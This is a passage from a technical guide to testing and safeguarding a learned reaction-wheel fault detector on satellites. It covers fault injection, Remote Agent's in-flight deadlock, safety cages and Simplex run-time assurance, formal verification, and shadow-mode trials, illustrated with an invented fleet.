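| Software simulation | Repeated alarms, clashes between responses, rare combinations of events | Mistakes in the simulated physics, timing on the flight computer |
| Controllers' satellite simulator | Wrong stored settings, clashes with planned operations, procedures that staff cannot follow | Behaviour that nobody put into the simulator |
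| Flight-like hardware on the ground | Timing faults, lost messages, shortages of memory or power | Effects of weightlessness, real sunlight and years of wear |
| Restricted test in orbit | How the real satellite turns, heats up and recharges | Rare faults, and dangerous cases that nobody would create on purpose |

In a simulation, the team can give the automatic response both correct and incorrect information. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) simulates a spacecraft with four reaction wheels that lose part of their effectiveness while it follows a changing course. One test gives the recovery controller inaccurate fault estimates. The operator could test the wheel switch the same way by telling the software that wheel 2 has lost half its torque when it has lost only a quarter.

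Controllers use their simulator to rehearse operations with real telecommands and procedures. These rehearsals help only if the simulator has the same settings as the satellite, which nobody checked for Hitomi's thrusters. Some teams also test motion physically before launch. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites experiments that used small drones in place of satellites.

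The first test in orbit can involve one satellite and its mildest response. A wheel switch takes five minutes and a ground contact lasts about ten, so engineers can start the switch by telecommand, watch all of it and reverse it if necessary. Safe mode lasts longer than one contact, so the operator needs convincing results from ground tests before trying it in orbit. *Space AI* (2025) similarly supports exploring learned recovery strategies in simulation, but requires verification, safe fallbacks and clear limits on authority for their use in orbit.

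### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA put a program called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. The program planned its own activities, carried them out, diagnosed faults by comparing telemetry with a model of the spacecraft, and selected repairs. It acted on its own diagnoses, although it did not learn from data.

The Remote Agent team's most realistic testbeds were in heavy demand, hard to set up and no faster than real time. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore ran the widest range of faults on simple simulators, the most likely serious faults on a more realistic testbed, and mostly normal operation on the best hardware. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the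 number of tests on each.

| Testbed | Equipment | Tests | Software releases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix computers | Planning software only | About 269 | 6 |
| Babybed | Ordinary processor, simple simulators | More than 300 | 6 |
| Papabed | Flight processor, official simulators | 10 | 1 |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware and simulators | 10 | 2 |
| DS1 Testbed | Spare flight hardware and simulators | 2 | 1 |

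The simulated faults included a camera switch stuck on, a failure on the data bus and a thruster valve stuck closed. The team also deliberately made Remote Agent use up memory, processor time and bandwidth to check that this could not endanger the probe. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely.

Remote Agent took control on 17 May. By about seven the next morning, it had not sent the planned command to stop the ion engine. The probe was healthy, but part of the program was stuck, and the team ended the run with about 70% of its objectives complete.

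*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains the fault. Two tasks in the program took turns sending each other signals. The first task checked whether a new signal had arrived and, if not, went to sleep until the next one. In flight, a signal arrived just after the check and just before the sleep, so the first task slept through it. The second task was waiting for a reply that only the first could send, so both waited indefinitely. The programmers had left out a safeguard, known as a critical section, that would have prevented a signal from arriving between the check and the sleep.

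A wheel switch could fail in the same way. Suppose the software checks whether the spare wheel has reached its speed and, if it hasn't, waits for a message saying that it has. If the message arrives after the check but before the software starts waiting, the software could miss it and keep waiting until wheel 2 seizes.

The fault never appeared on the ground despite thousands of opportunities, including more than 300 hours of system-level testing. It depended on the exact order in which the computer ran the tasks. The tests did not control that order, and small differences in the operating environment can change it. Bernard and colleagues add that the tests focused on Remote Agent's knowledge of the spacecraft and exercised the underlying program mainly as a side effect.

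In 1997, two years before the fault in flight, a NASA group found the same kind of error using a model checker, a tool that examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. It was one of five errors the group found in one part of Remote Agent. Programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after that study, and nobody repeated the analysis. After the flight, the group examined the code without knowing where the fault was and found it with the model checker within a weekend.

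Model checking takes a lot of work. The 1997 group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. ECSS warns that mathematical verification becomes difficult for all but very simple neural networks. For the satellite fleet, the best candidate for model checking is therefore the conventional software that carries out the wheel switch, because it is short and has to work however accurate the detector is.

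The team quickly wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project refused to upload it because it had not been tested enough. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes the timing error as safe to leave in place for the rest of the experiment. The team took about ten hours to prepare and test a new six-hour run, with a backup procedure in case the program got stuck again. Not uploading the correction was sensible, since a hurried fix could have introduced a worse fault. On DART, by contrast, schedule pressure led to inadequate testing of a late change, according to the investigation findings quoted in *NASA Finally (Sort of) Releases DART Failure Report* (Cowing, 2006).

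The second run met the remaining objectives but exposed another problem when a message about the ion engine got lost, leaving Remote Agent with a wrong record of the engine's state. The mismatch did no harm. The designers had known that lost messages could cause such a mismatch, and sending the engine's state at regular intervals would have prevented it. Engineers testing the wheel switch can delete each message in turn and check that the software recovers.

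### Adding faults artificially

Fault injection means creating a fault on purpose to test how the system responds. It is needed because real wheel failures are too rare to provide enough test cases, and operators won't wear out a bearing in orbit to create more. The simplest form changes only the telemetry, as Capelli and colleagues did in their April 2026 study. They altered the 16-sample windows in five ways. Each disturbance was about as strong as the signal, so the sizes below apply if a typical reading is 1.

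| Artificial anomaly | Change to the 16 samples | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A different random amount added to each | Typically 1 |
| Offset | The same amount added to or subtracted from all | 1 |
| Impulse | One sample jumps up or down | 4 |
| Step | The first or last eight shift together | 1.4 |
| Spectral alteration | A mathematical rotation mixes the samples | The pattern changes, the total energy does not |

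Offsets on a single wheel were the hardest to detect. A random offset window would have a higher anomaly score than a random normal window 97% of the time, compared with about 100% for the other types. An offset is also one of the closest matches to a worn bearing, but on wheel 2, an offset of this size would add 0.4 amperes, which has 16 times the energy of the 0.1 amperes that early wear adds.

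The artificial faults are also unrealistic because Capelli and colleagues applied the same type of disturbance to all four measurements from a wheel. When a real bearing wears, the current rises first, the temperature follows slowly, and the motor holds the speed steady. A window of 16 samples may be too short to contain a gradual change. The study shows one real anomaly, which resembled an offset or step, but one example is not enough to establish how many real faults the detector would catch.

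Results from Koch and colleagues suggest that artificial faults can be easier to detect than real ones. Their detector for a simulated micrometeoroid impact on a solar array had an accuracy of 0.999, while their detectors for two real anomalies, a disturbed attitude sensor and the damaged antenna, reached 0.825 and 0.923. Three cases with different detectors are weak evidence, but an operator should be wary of a near-perfect score on faults that its own team invented.

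In a closed-loop test, injecting the cause of a fault is better than injecting its symptoms. If the team adds 0.1 amperes to the current readings, the simulated wheel still turns normally and will never seize. If the team increases the friction in the simulated bearing, the current and temperature rise together, and the wheel seizes unless the response comes in time. Repeating the test with smaller increases in friction shows the weakest fault the detector can identify by its deadline at minute 35.

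The computer running the model can fail too, so ECSS suggests changing individual bits in the model's stored parameters to imitate the effect of radiation. It also recommends giving the whole system data unlike anything in the training set to check that the conventional backups take over properly.

### A test matrix for the wheel detector

The matrix below combines the condition of wheel 2, the alarm and the outcome of the response. The last column describes a wheel switch, and a failed response means the spare does not start.

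| Case | Wheel 2 | Alarm | Response | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | None | None | Normal service |
| 2 | Healthy | False, on wheel 2 | Succeeds | The spare takes over and engineers can reverse the switch |
| 3 | Healthy | False, on wheel 2 | Fails | Wheel 2 keeps running |
| 4 | Failing | Correct | Succeeds | The spare takes over before minute 40 |
| 5 | Failing | Correct | Fails | Safe mode takes over |
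| 6 | Failing | Wrong, on wheel 1 | Succeeds | Wheel 2 seizes, and the rotation rule starts safe mode |
| 7 | Failing | Wrong, on wheel 1 | Fails | Wheel 1 keeps running, wheel 2 seizes, and the rotation rule starts safe mode |
| 8 | Failing | None | None | Wheel 2 seizes, and the rotation rule starts safe mode |

The team should run each case in each of the satellite's five operating modes: taking images, turning to a new target, passing through an eclipse, talking to the ground and changing orbit. Cases 2 to 7 also need separate runs for the wheel switch, safe mode and thruster control. That makes 20 runs per mode and 100 in total. If each run covers 24 hours of satellite time, the full set would take 100 days on flight hardware but about two weeks on a simulator that runs seven times faster. The team can then use the hardware to repeat the few cases that depend most on timing.

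A hundred test runs still leave out most of the possible start times. Remote Agent's planning tests covered every pair of parameter values, but at least one serious problem depended on three values at once. The testers had also assumed that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. Late in the project, the team identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The team found two new bugs this way without trying all 172,800 possible start times.

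The same approach suits the wheel detector. The software's situation changes when sunlight ends, a contact begins, a burn starts or the spare wheel reaches its speed, so the team can trigger the response just before, during and just after each of these events.

### Forcing a false alarm at the worst moment

At the earlier example's rate of 0.053 false alarms per satellite-year, a satellite would have its first false alarm after about 19 years. Rather than wait for one, the team can set the alarm signal by hand on a healthy satellite and let the response run. The team doesn't have to invent faulty telemetry for this test, and the result doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy.

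Each response has a different worst moment. The table gives one for each, with illustrative limits that the satellite has to meet.

| | Switch to spare wheel | Safe mode | Thruster control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | Halfway through a fast turn | Just before an eclipse, with the battery low | During an orbit-change burn |
| Power | Battery stays above 60% | Battery stays above 30% and charges in the next sunlight | Battery stays above 50% |
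| Pointing | Error stays below 2 degrees and falls below 0.1 within ten minutes | Panels face within 20 degrees of the Sun 15 minutes after the eclipse | Error stays below 5 degrees |
| Temperature | All units stay within limits | All units stay within limits for 24 hours | All units, including the thrusters, stay within limits |
| Propellant | None used | None used | No more than 20 days' worth used |

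The test has a 24-hour requirement because damage can develop slowly. Mars Global Surveyor's batteries may have taken up to 12 hours to run down, so a one-hour test could have looked like a success. The satellite should also make contact at the next scheduled pass, and the forced alarm should not trigger a second response.

These tests also check the resource-use figures used to set the error limits. If a needless thruster response uses 30 days' worth of propellant instead of 20, the response fails the test, and the break-even precision rises from 28.6% to 37.5%.

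For safe mode, the earlier calculation changed its answer when a needless response had about a 1% chance of destroying the satellite. The team can look for evidence on this by repeating the forced alarm in a simulation under randomly varied conditions. If the true chance of losing the satellite is $q$, the probability of $n$ runs without a loss is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each run had a 1% chance of losing the satellite, the probability of 299 independent runs without a loss would be just under 5%. So 299 simulated runs without a loss would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the chance of loss per run is below 1%. This result applies only to the simulated satellite. If a thruster setting is wrong on the real satellite but right in the simulator, the automatic response could destroy the real satellite the first time it is triggered.

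### Testing the compressed detector again

A detector often has to shrink to fit an onboard computer. Quantization, a common method, replaces precise numbers with coarser ones. If 256 steps cover currents from 0 to 10 amperes, each step is about 0.04 amperes, so an extra 0.1 amperes from a worn bearing is only two or three steps. The model's internal values also lose precision, and these small errors can build up from one layer to the next.

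Koch and colleagues tested three detectors before and after moving them towards flight hardware. The last column comes from the share of normal samples that each detector did not flag.

| Detector and version | Accuracy | Recall | Normal samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude sensor, original | 0.825 | 0.752 | 10% |
| Attitude sensor, quantized | 0.589 | 0.736 | 56% |
| Attitude sensor, trained for quantization | 0.661 | 0.647 | 33% |
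| Antenna, original | 0.923 | 0.919 | 7% |
| Antenna, on the hardware accelerator | 0.810 | 0.933 | 29% |
| Solar array, original | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Solar array, quantized | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

Quantization barely changed the attitude-sensor detector's recall, but it made the detector flag more than five times as many normal samples. A team that checked only whether the smaller version still caught the known fault would have missed the increase in false alarms. Training the model with quantization in mind recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy in Koch and colleagues' results, although they write that it can recover the loss.

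The antenna detector got worse for another reason, which Koch and colleagues suspect was a different part of the hardware interfering with its memory. The detector kept its accuracy when the team imported it into the accelerator's software, but lost that accuracy on the team's own hardware set-up. Testing the final model on a workstation would not have exposed this problem, so ECSS recommends repeating the tests on the target hardware, where the team can also measure speed, memory and power consumption. ECSS also lists tools that search for inputs on which the original and compressed models disagree.

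After replaying the recordings through the flight version, the operator should repeat the closed-loop cases that depend on timing. If the smaller computer delays the alarm on wheel 2 from minute 30 to minute 36, the wheel switch comes too late, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

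## Limiting the response with independent checks

Testing can show that wrong alarms are rare, but it can't rule them out. The operator can also use the safety cage that the ECSS handbook recommends to limit the effects of a wrong alarm. The cage lets engineers contain the errors listed in the failure table without first proving that the learned model will never make them.

### Invariants, warnings and interventions

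A safety cage is a set of rules that keep a system out of catastrophic states. Each rule protects a safety invariant, a condition under which the system can still avoid harm. ECSS gives the example of a component that has become too warm to work at its best. The heat hasn't damaged it yet but will if the temperature keeps rising, so the component is in a warning region and the cage has to intervene.

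An intervention can be an inhibition, which prevents a change, or an action, which forces one. Blocking a command to stop wheel 2 is an inhibition, and starting safe mode is an action. Inhibitions protect against false alarms but not missed faults, which produce no command to block. The cage therefore also needs rules that monitor the satellite itself and can trigger actions without an alarm.

For each failure in the failure table, ECSS recommends asking which intervention could stop it, which rules should govern that intervention, and which option restricts the learned software least. For anomaly detection, the handbook's default is a cage that runs synchronously with the detector and checks each alarm before a response begins.

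### Tools for building a cage

The handbook lists several tools, which designers often combine. The last column applies them to the wheel detector.

| Tool | How it works | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Blocks an output under a fixed condition | No wheel switch during an orbit-change burn |
| Voting | Compares the results of several methods | Switch only if two out of three methods find a fault |
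| Reference software | Calculates the expected value from physics | Expected motor current at each speed |
| Input-distribution check | Compares new data with the training data | No response at wheel speeds missing from the training data |
| Reference hardware | Checks the result with another sensor | Housing temperature confirms extra friction |
| Hardware gate | Physically blocks or limits a command | An electrical switch keeps the thruster valves closed |

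Votes can have different weights. On the handbook's lunar lander, a conventional distance estimate could be given more weight relative to the learned one as the lander approaches the surface. The handbook also describes a planned rendezvous in orbit, in which image-recognition software will measure the distance to another spacecraft. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, will calculate the range of plausible distances. A measurement outside this range can raise an alarm, and the spacecraft can then rely on its other sensors or move away.

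An anomaly detector is supposed to flag unfamiliar data, whereas for most learned software such data is a reason to distrust the output. An input-distribution check that rejected all unfamiliar data would therefore also reject real faults. On the example satellite, the check should cover operating conditions, such as wheel speed and operating mode, but not the motor current that reveals the worn bearing.

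### Why the cage should be conventional and separate

The handbook advises against mitigating machine learning with more machine learning because two models can fail on the same unfamiliar data, a statistical model can bring new failure modes into the cage, and conventional software is easier to qualify.

For category B software, ECSS suggests that the detector and the cage share as little hardware as possible, including power supply, memory and data connections, so that no failure in the detector can spread to the cage. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that runs the complex controller on an ordinary microprocessor and the safety functions on a separate chip with circuits configured for that purpose.

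Running the independent checks on a separate chip does not protect against mistakes in the checks themselves. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a design with a backup guarantees safety only if the backup and the software that switches to it both run correctly.

### A cage for the wheel detector

The cage for the invented fleet starts with a friction test that doesn't use the current sensor. The cage turns off a wheel's motor for 20 seconds and measures how much the wheel slows down. With $J$ for the wheel's moment of inertia, which is its resistance to changes in speed, and $\Delta\omega$ for the speed lost in time $\Delta t$, the friction torque is

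$$\tau=J\,\frac{\Delta\omega}{\Delta t}$$

At its usual speed, a healthy wheel loses 40 revolutions per minute (rpm) in 20 seconds. Wheel 2 needs 0.5 amperes instead of 0.4 to hold that speed, so its friction is about a quarter higher and it loses 50 rpm. The cage treats a loss of more than 45 rpm as a worn bearing. If the wheel named in the alarm passes the test, the cage tests the other two running wheels and switches off whichever one fails.

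| Rule | Condition | If the satellite does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre lockout | No fast turn or burn is under way | Wait up to three minutes, then block the switch |
| Daily limit | No wheel switch in the past 24 hours | Block the switch |
| Power and attitude | Battery above 65%, pointing error below 1 degree | Block the switch |
| Friction test | One wheel loses more than 45 rpm in 20 seconds | Block the switch |
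| Timeout | The spare reaches its speed within six minutes | Stop the spare and return control to the conventional FDIR, which starts safe mode |

Whenever the cage blocks a switch, it alerts the ground and records its own inputs and outputs along with the detector's, as ECSS recommends. The daily limit exists because the satellite has only one spare, so a second switch would bring back a wheel that the cage had already rejected. The conventional rule that starts safe mode when the satellite turns too fast stays active whether or not there has been an alarm.

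In the first example, a false alarm, the current sensor on healthy wheel 2 develops a fault and reads 0.5 amperes. The detector raises an alarm at minute 30, when the battery is at 85% and no manoeuvre is under way. Wheel 2 loses 40 rpm in the friction test and passes, as do the other two wheels, so the cage has blocked the switch to the spare by minute 32. Wheel 2 keeps running, the spare remains available, and engineers receive the alert at minute 90. While the alarm lasts, the cage repeats the test only every ten minutes to limit how often it disturbs the satellite's pointing.

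Now suppose the bearing really is worn and a stored telecommand is due to start an orbit-change burn at minute 32. If the cage let the burn begin, the lockout could delay the switch to the spare wheel until it was too late. The cage therefore postpones any burn due in the next few minutes, except one meant to avoid a collision. Wheel 2 loses 50 rpm, and the spare starts at minute 31 and takes over at minute 36, four minutes before wheel 2 would have seized.

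If the spare doesn't start, the timeout ends the attempt at minute 37 and safe mode is ready by minute 39. That leaves one minute to spare, which a second test would use up if the alarm identified the wrong wheel. The operator could gain time by shortening the detector's ten-minute confirmation period, since the friction test now removes many false alarms.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

The safety cage resembles an older design called Simplex, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers originally used Simplex to test and update new controllers on safety-critical systems. It also works for neural networks, because the monitor does not depend on how the high-performance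 controller works.

Run-time assurance is the broader name for checks that operate between a complex controller and the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe two ways to intervene. With $u_{\text{des}}$ for the command the complex controller wants and $u_b$ for the backup's command, a switching system sends

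$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted path stays safe}\\ u_b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An optimisation filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, while a switching system hands control to a backup. If a controller commands five newtons of thrust and the safe maximum is three, the filter sends three. The filter interferes less than switching, but it can't scale down an alarm, which is either on or off. Switching therefore suits the decision to start a response, while a filter could limit the thruster firings that follow.

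Hobbs and colleagues call safe mode a rudimentary form of run-time assurance, because it takes over after a fault but stops the mission. Their programme, run by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, developed less drastic interventions for satellites working close to each other. These enforced constraints on separation, speed, temperature, battery charge, pointing and fuel. The team used optimisation filters where it could, and switching for constraints that did not fit the filters' mathematics, such as total fuel use.

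A Simplex system can also return control to the complex controller once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. For the wheel detector, returning control should wait for engineers, because the satellite may be stable in safe mode even if the detector was wrong about the wheel.

### Spacecraft studies from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, a neural network controlled the attitude of InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety cage that would shut the network down at once if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. The software also capped wheel speed and torque, and later experiments were limited to 15 minutes. In the first test, the network brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds.

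After a shutdown, InnoCube idles. This is acceptable for a short experiment on a satellite with modest pointing requirements, but the invented satellite would stop pointing at the Sun if it idled. The flight is good evidence that a small satellite can run a learned controller within simple limits. It is weaker evidence that such limits would work for a fault detector, because they would also have to handle faults the detector misses.

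The network had trained without the 20-degree limit, so the InnoCube team trained it further to respect the new restrictions. Hobbs and colleagues found that simulated controllers trained with a safety filter switched on came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised the filter's interventions. A team could create a similar dependence by tuning the wheel detector only on the alarms that pass the cage, so the team should also measure the detector's errors without the cage.

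*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* adds a watchdog, a statistical model that predicts a neural network's performance from its internal activity. The network pointed a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into a flight test, the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement because it had to turn away from the Sun. The performance the watchdog predicted had started to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

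Six minutes would be enough to switch wheels, but this was one scenario, and the network was behaving as intended. The paper leaves results for its safety guardrails to future work. The watchdog is also a model fitted to simulated data, so under the ECSS advice it would be better suited to warning engineers than to guarding a response.

*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a rule layer that approves, flags or blocks every command from a satellite's learned software. Its six checks cover power, temperature, battery charge, collision risk, radiation faults and the network's confidence. The design exists only in simulation, and some of the rules would need work before flight. For example, one rule requires the power generated to exceed the load by at least 0.5 watts. Because the simulated solar panels generate nothing during an eclipse, this rule, taken literally,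 would then reject every action, including a wheel switch that could save the satellite.

The confidence check runs the same neural network 20 times with random parts turned off and measures how much the answers vary. This may reveal uncertainty, but it fails if the network is consistently wrong.

Learned software can also adjust a conventional controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) compares this hybrid design with a purely learned controller. The best learned controller beat the conventional one in normal conditions, but the hybrid is the main candidate for flight because the researchers want a system that copes better with unfamiliar conditions.

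### What formal verification can and cannot prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case covered by a model of the system. The wheel cage is small enough to verify this way. If it has four phases (idle, testing, switching and safe mode) and five yes-or-no conditions, there are 128 combinations. Adding a 24-hour timer that counts minutes raises this to 184,320, which a model checker can search completely. The model checker could prove that the cage never stops wheel 2 before the spare is up to speed, or never allows two switches in a day.

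A cage that blocked every switch would also pass both of these checks, so engineers also need to prove that the system eventually takes useful action. For example, they could prove that a switch always starts when a wheel fails the friction test and the satellite meets the other conditions.

The detector is much harder to verify. With 12 channels and 16 samples per channel, each with 256 possible values, it has more than 10<sup>460</sup> possible inputs. Verification tools can check whole groups of inputs at once, but only for fairly simple networks. Hobbs and colleagues worked with Stanford researchers who proved that a network steering a spacecraft in two dimensions would always dock it, and never too fast, from any starting point in a limited area. They describe this result as state of the art, but also as a sign that such problems still have to be small and simple.

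Faster tools would not solve the whole problem, because nobody has a formula that separates the telemetry of every worn bearing from that of every healthy one. Engineers might prove that changing the current by 0.01 amperes doesn't change the detector's answer for a given recording, but that answer could still be wrong. They would still need to test the detector for false alarms and missed faults.

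A proof about the cage also covers only its logic, not the values engineers enter. If an engineer enters 4.5 rpm instead of 45 for the friction test, every healthy wheel will fail it, and the cage will switch off a good wheel while following its verified rules. Hitomi's thruster settings had a mistake of this kind.

### When the cage blocks a real fault

Operators adopt learned detectors to find faults that conventional checks miss, but requiring a conventional check to approve each alarm could block the response to those same faults. ECSS acknowledges this problem and advises against making the cage too tight or too loose. For example, if the wheel cage used the old current limit of 0.9 amperes, it would block the alarm at 0.5 amperes and make the detector useless.

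The friction test can be much more sensitive because it runs only after an alarm. Suppose it wrongly finds a worn bearing on 5% of healthy satellites. It would raise about 26,000 false alarms per satellite-year if it ran by itself every minute. When it runs only after the detector raises an alarm, it cuts the fleet's false alarms from 26.3 a year to 1.3, if the two make mistakes independently. If the test also misses 10% of worn bearings, the system catches 6.75 faults a year instead of 7.5.

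Whether this is worthwhile depends on the response. The table uses the earlier values of 50 days saved per fault caught and 0.1, 2 or 20 days lost per needless response.

| Response | Net days gained a year without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to spare wheel | 372 | 337 |
| Safe mode | 322 | 335 |
| Thruster control | −151 | 311 |

The test makes thruster control worthwhile and slightly improves safe mode, but it makes the wheel switch worse, because a needless switch does so little harm. The table assumes that every correct alarm names the right wheel. If one in ten names the wrong wheel, the result without the test drops to 335 days, and the test roughly makes up for its drawbacks by finding the right one. The operator should therefore decide how strict the checks are separately for each response.

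A cage can also delay a response instead of rejecting it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for self-driving cars. When the learned software suggests an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the limits that action would break and requests another. It takes over only if the second action is also unsafe. The three-minute wait in the manoeuvre lockout is a simple version of this. *Space AI* recommends sending ambiguous cases to the ground, which would work for many slow faults but not for a wheel that seizes in 40 minutes.

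### When the checks share a sensor

Separate software gives little protection if it uses the same bad data as the controller. During the experiments, InnoCube estimated its attitude from its gyroscope alone, and the cage relied on the same gyroscope to limit the turning rate. A gyroscope stuck at zero could therefore have hidden a fast rotation from both the controller and the cage.

The wheel cage does better, but it isn't fully independent. Its friction test doesn't use the current sensor, but it does rely on the speed sensor, which the detector also uses. The cage could confirm the result with the satellite's gyroscope, because a slowing wheel makes the satellite turn slightly, while a faulty speed sensor would not.

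Both checks can be wrong for the same reason even when all the sensors work. A short period of higher friction in a healthy wheel, like those on Sentinel-3, could trigger the detector and then make the wheel fail the friction test. If one in ten false alarms had a cause like this, 3.8 a year would get through the cage instead of 1.3. The test team can measure this overlap by running the friction test after real false alarms, without letting the result start a switch.

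Under the proof by Bansal and colleagues, a safety layer can use the output of learned software only if that software is independent of the function being checked, which rules out anything that feeds into that function. For example, a learned program might fill gaps in the telemetry before the detector reads it. If the safety layer used the same filled-in data, one mistake could cause a false alarm and also lead the safety layer to accept it, so the safety layer should read the original measurements. The proof assumes that all sensors work, so a satellite operator still has to analyse sensor faults separately. The team tested the design only on simulated cars.

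### Switching to the backup in time

The system can pass through unsafe states while control switches from the learned software to a backup, as ECSS warns. Simplex designs deal with this by switching early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes acceptable states from recoverable states, where the backup still has time to keep the system safe. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change between checks.

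Suppose the example satellite's battery must stay above 30%. After wheel 2 seizes, the satellite uses 2% of its battery per minute. Safe mode takes two minutes to point the panels at the Sun, which uses 4%. The cage checks the battery only once a minute, so the satellite can use another 2% between checks. Safe mode therefore has to start by the time the battery reaches 36%.

Just before an eclipse, a 36% charge is far too low to start safe mode. If safe mode uses 1% per minute during 35 minutes of darkness, it has to start at about 71%. The cage's 65% limit for a wheel switch is then also too low, because if the spare wheel failed to start, too little charge would remain for safe mode. The operator could raise the limit before each eclipse or move to safe mode without trying the spare.

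The calculation has to cover temperature as well as battery charge. Mars Global Surveyor overheated a battery. To avoid the same failure, the wheel cage needs to predict temperatures in the new orientation before it starts safe mode, and it needs a second safe orientation to use if the first would be too hot.

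## Running the detector in orbit without authority to act

Recordings and simulators contain only situations that somebody saved or thought of. In shadow mode, the detector runs on live telemetry from satellites in service, but its outputs control nothing. An alarm on wheel 2 goes into a log, and the operator later works out whether the alarm was right and what the automatic response would have done.

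A shadow trial measures false alarms well, because the detector can raise one during any hour of normal flight. Few real faults occur during the trial, so it is a poor measure of how often the detector misses them. It also can't measure the effects of the automatic response, because no response takes place.

A detector without authority can still do harm if it runs on board, because it uses memory, power and processor time that other software needs. The company Advanced Space (2024) tested neural-network programs on CAPSTONE, a spacecraft at the Moon. One program detects navigation problems and another designs manoeuvres. The company reports that the first experiment with the manoeuvre program triggered a software failure, which accidentally tested the onboard error handling. The operator can avoid this risk by running the detector on the ground with a copy of the telemetry, but the data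 then arrive late and may be incomplete.

### What to log

The log has to contain enough for engineers to reconstruct each alarm weeks later.

| What to record | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Detector version, threshold and confirmation rule | Results for one version may not apply to the next |
| Time when the alarm could have gone out | After minute 35, it is too late to switch wheels |
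| The readings the detector used, including gaps | Engineers can repeat the calculation and look for bad data |
| The wheel named and the response selected | A correct alarm can still stop the wrong wheel |
| Battery charge, attitude, operating mode and stored telecommands | These determine whether the safety cage would have allowed the response |
| What the satellite and its controllers actually did | Their actions may have caused the alarm or hidden a fault |

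The operator also needs a record that the detector was running during quiet periods, because a crashed detector raises no false alarms. If the detector was down for 10% of a trial, 60 satellite-years of flight provide only 54 satellite-years of evidence. Storing a two-byte score every minute provides this record and takes about a megabyte per satellite-year. Feeding the detector a copy of the telemetry with a known fault pattern once a day confirms that it can still raise an alarm.

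The team can also use the stored scores to calculate how many alarms a different threshold would have produced. But if the team picks a new threshold because it removes the false alarms in the log, the team needs to test that threshold in a new trial.

### Deciding whether an alarm was right

Judging alarms afterwards can be harder than collecting them. Dijkstra (2025), in *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in XMM-Newton Instrument Telemetry Data*, searched old telemetry from an ESA X-ray telescope and obtained 40 detections in three temperature-related channels. Three matched anomaly reports from the telescope's engineers. An instrument engineer could discuss only three of the others, and all three were real anomalies. These results are encouraging, but the other 34 detections remain unjudged, so the precision could be anywhere from 15% to 100%.

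Dijkstra also removed errors caused by the forecasting method and repeats of a recurring spike to arrive at the 40 detections. That makes sense for a catalogue of anomalies. In a shadow trial, the operator should count alarms before any such filtering, unless the live detector will use the same filter, because each alarm could have started a response.

ECSS noted in 2024 that ESA and other space agencies had no finished standard for qualifying AI, so the operator has to write its own rules for these verdicts. For the wheel detector, an alarm should count as right only if a wheel was failing and needed a response, which rules out alarms caused by faulty sensors. Alarms that nobody can explain should count as false. It also helps to wait a month before the final verdict, since a bearing in early wear may look healthy on the day of the alarm.

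If controllers act on an alarm, they may never learn whether it was correct. For example, a reaction wheel that they rest as a precaution may never seize, even if the detector was right. Hiding alarms from the controllers would avoid this problem, but the operator could lose a wheel that it might have saved. A reasonable compromise is to log each alarm before telling the controllers, and to mark the case as uncertain if they intervene.

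### Counting the actions

Suppose the invented fleet runs the confirmed detector in shadow mode for 44 days, a total of 60 satellite-years, and the detector raises four alarms. The intended response to an alarm is a switch to the spare wheel, subject to the safety cage. The cage's friction test is an action, so the detector cannot start it in strict shadow mode. Engineers instead send the test by telecommand at the next contact.

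| Satellite | What engineers find | Verdict | What the response would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | A new calibration with a ten-minute series of fast turns | False | The cage blocks the switch |
| 112 | A current sensor that still reads too high; the wheel passes the friction test | False | The cage blocks the switch |
| 287 | Wheel 2 seized ten minutes after the alarm | Right | The spare takes over in time |
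| 350 | A brief rise in temperature; the wheel passes the friction test 70 minutes later | Unexplained, so counted as false | Possibly a needless switch, so counted as one |

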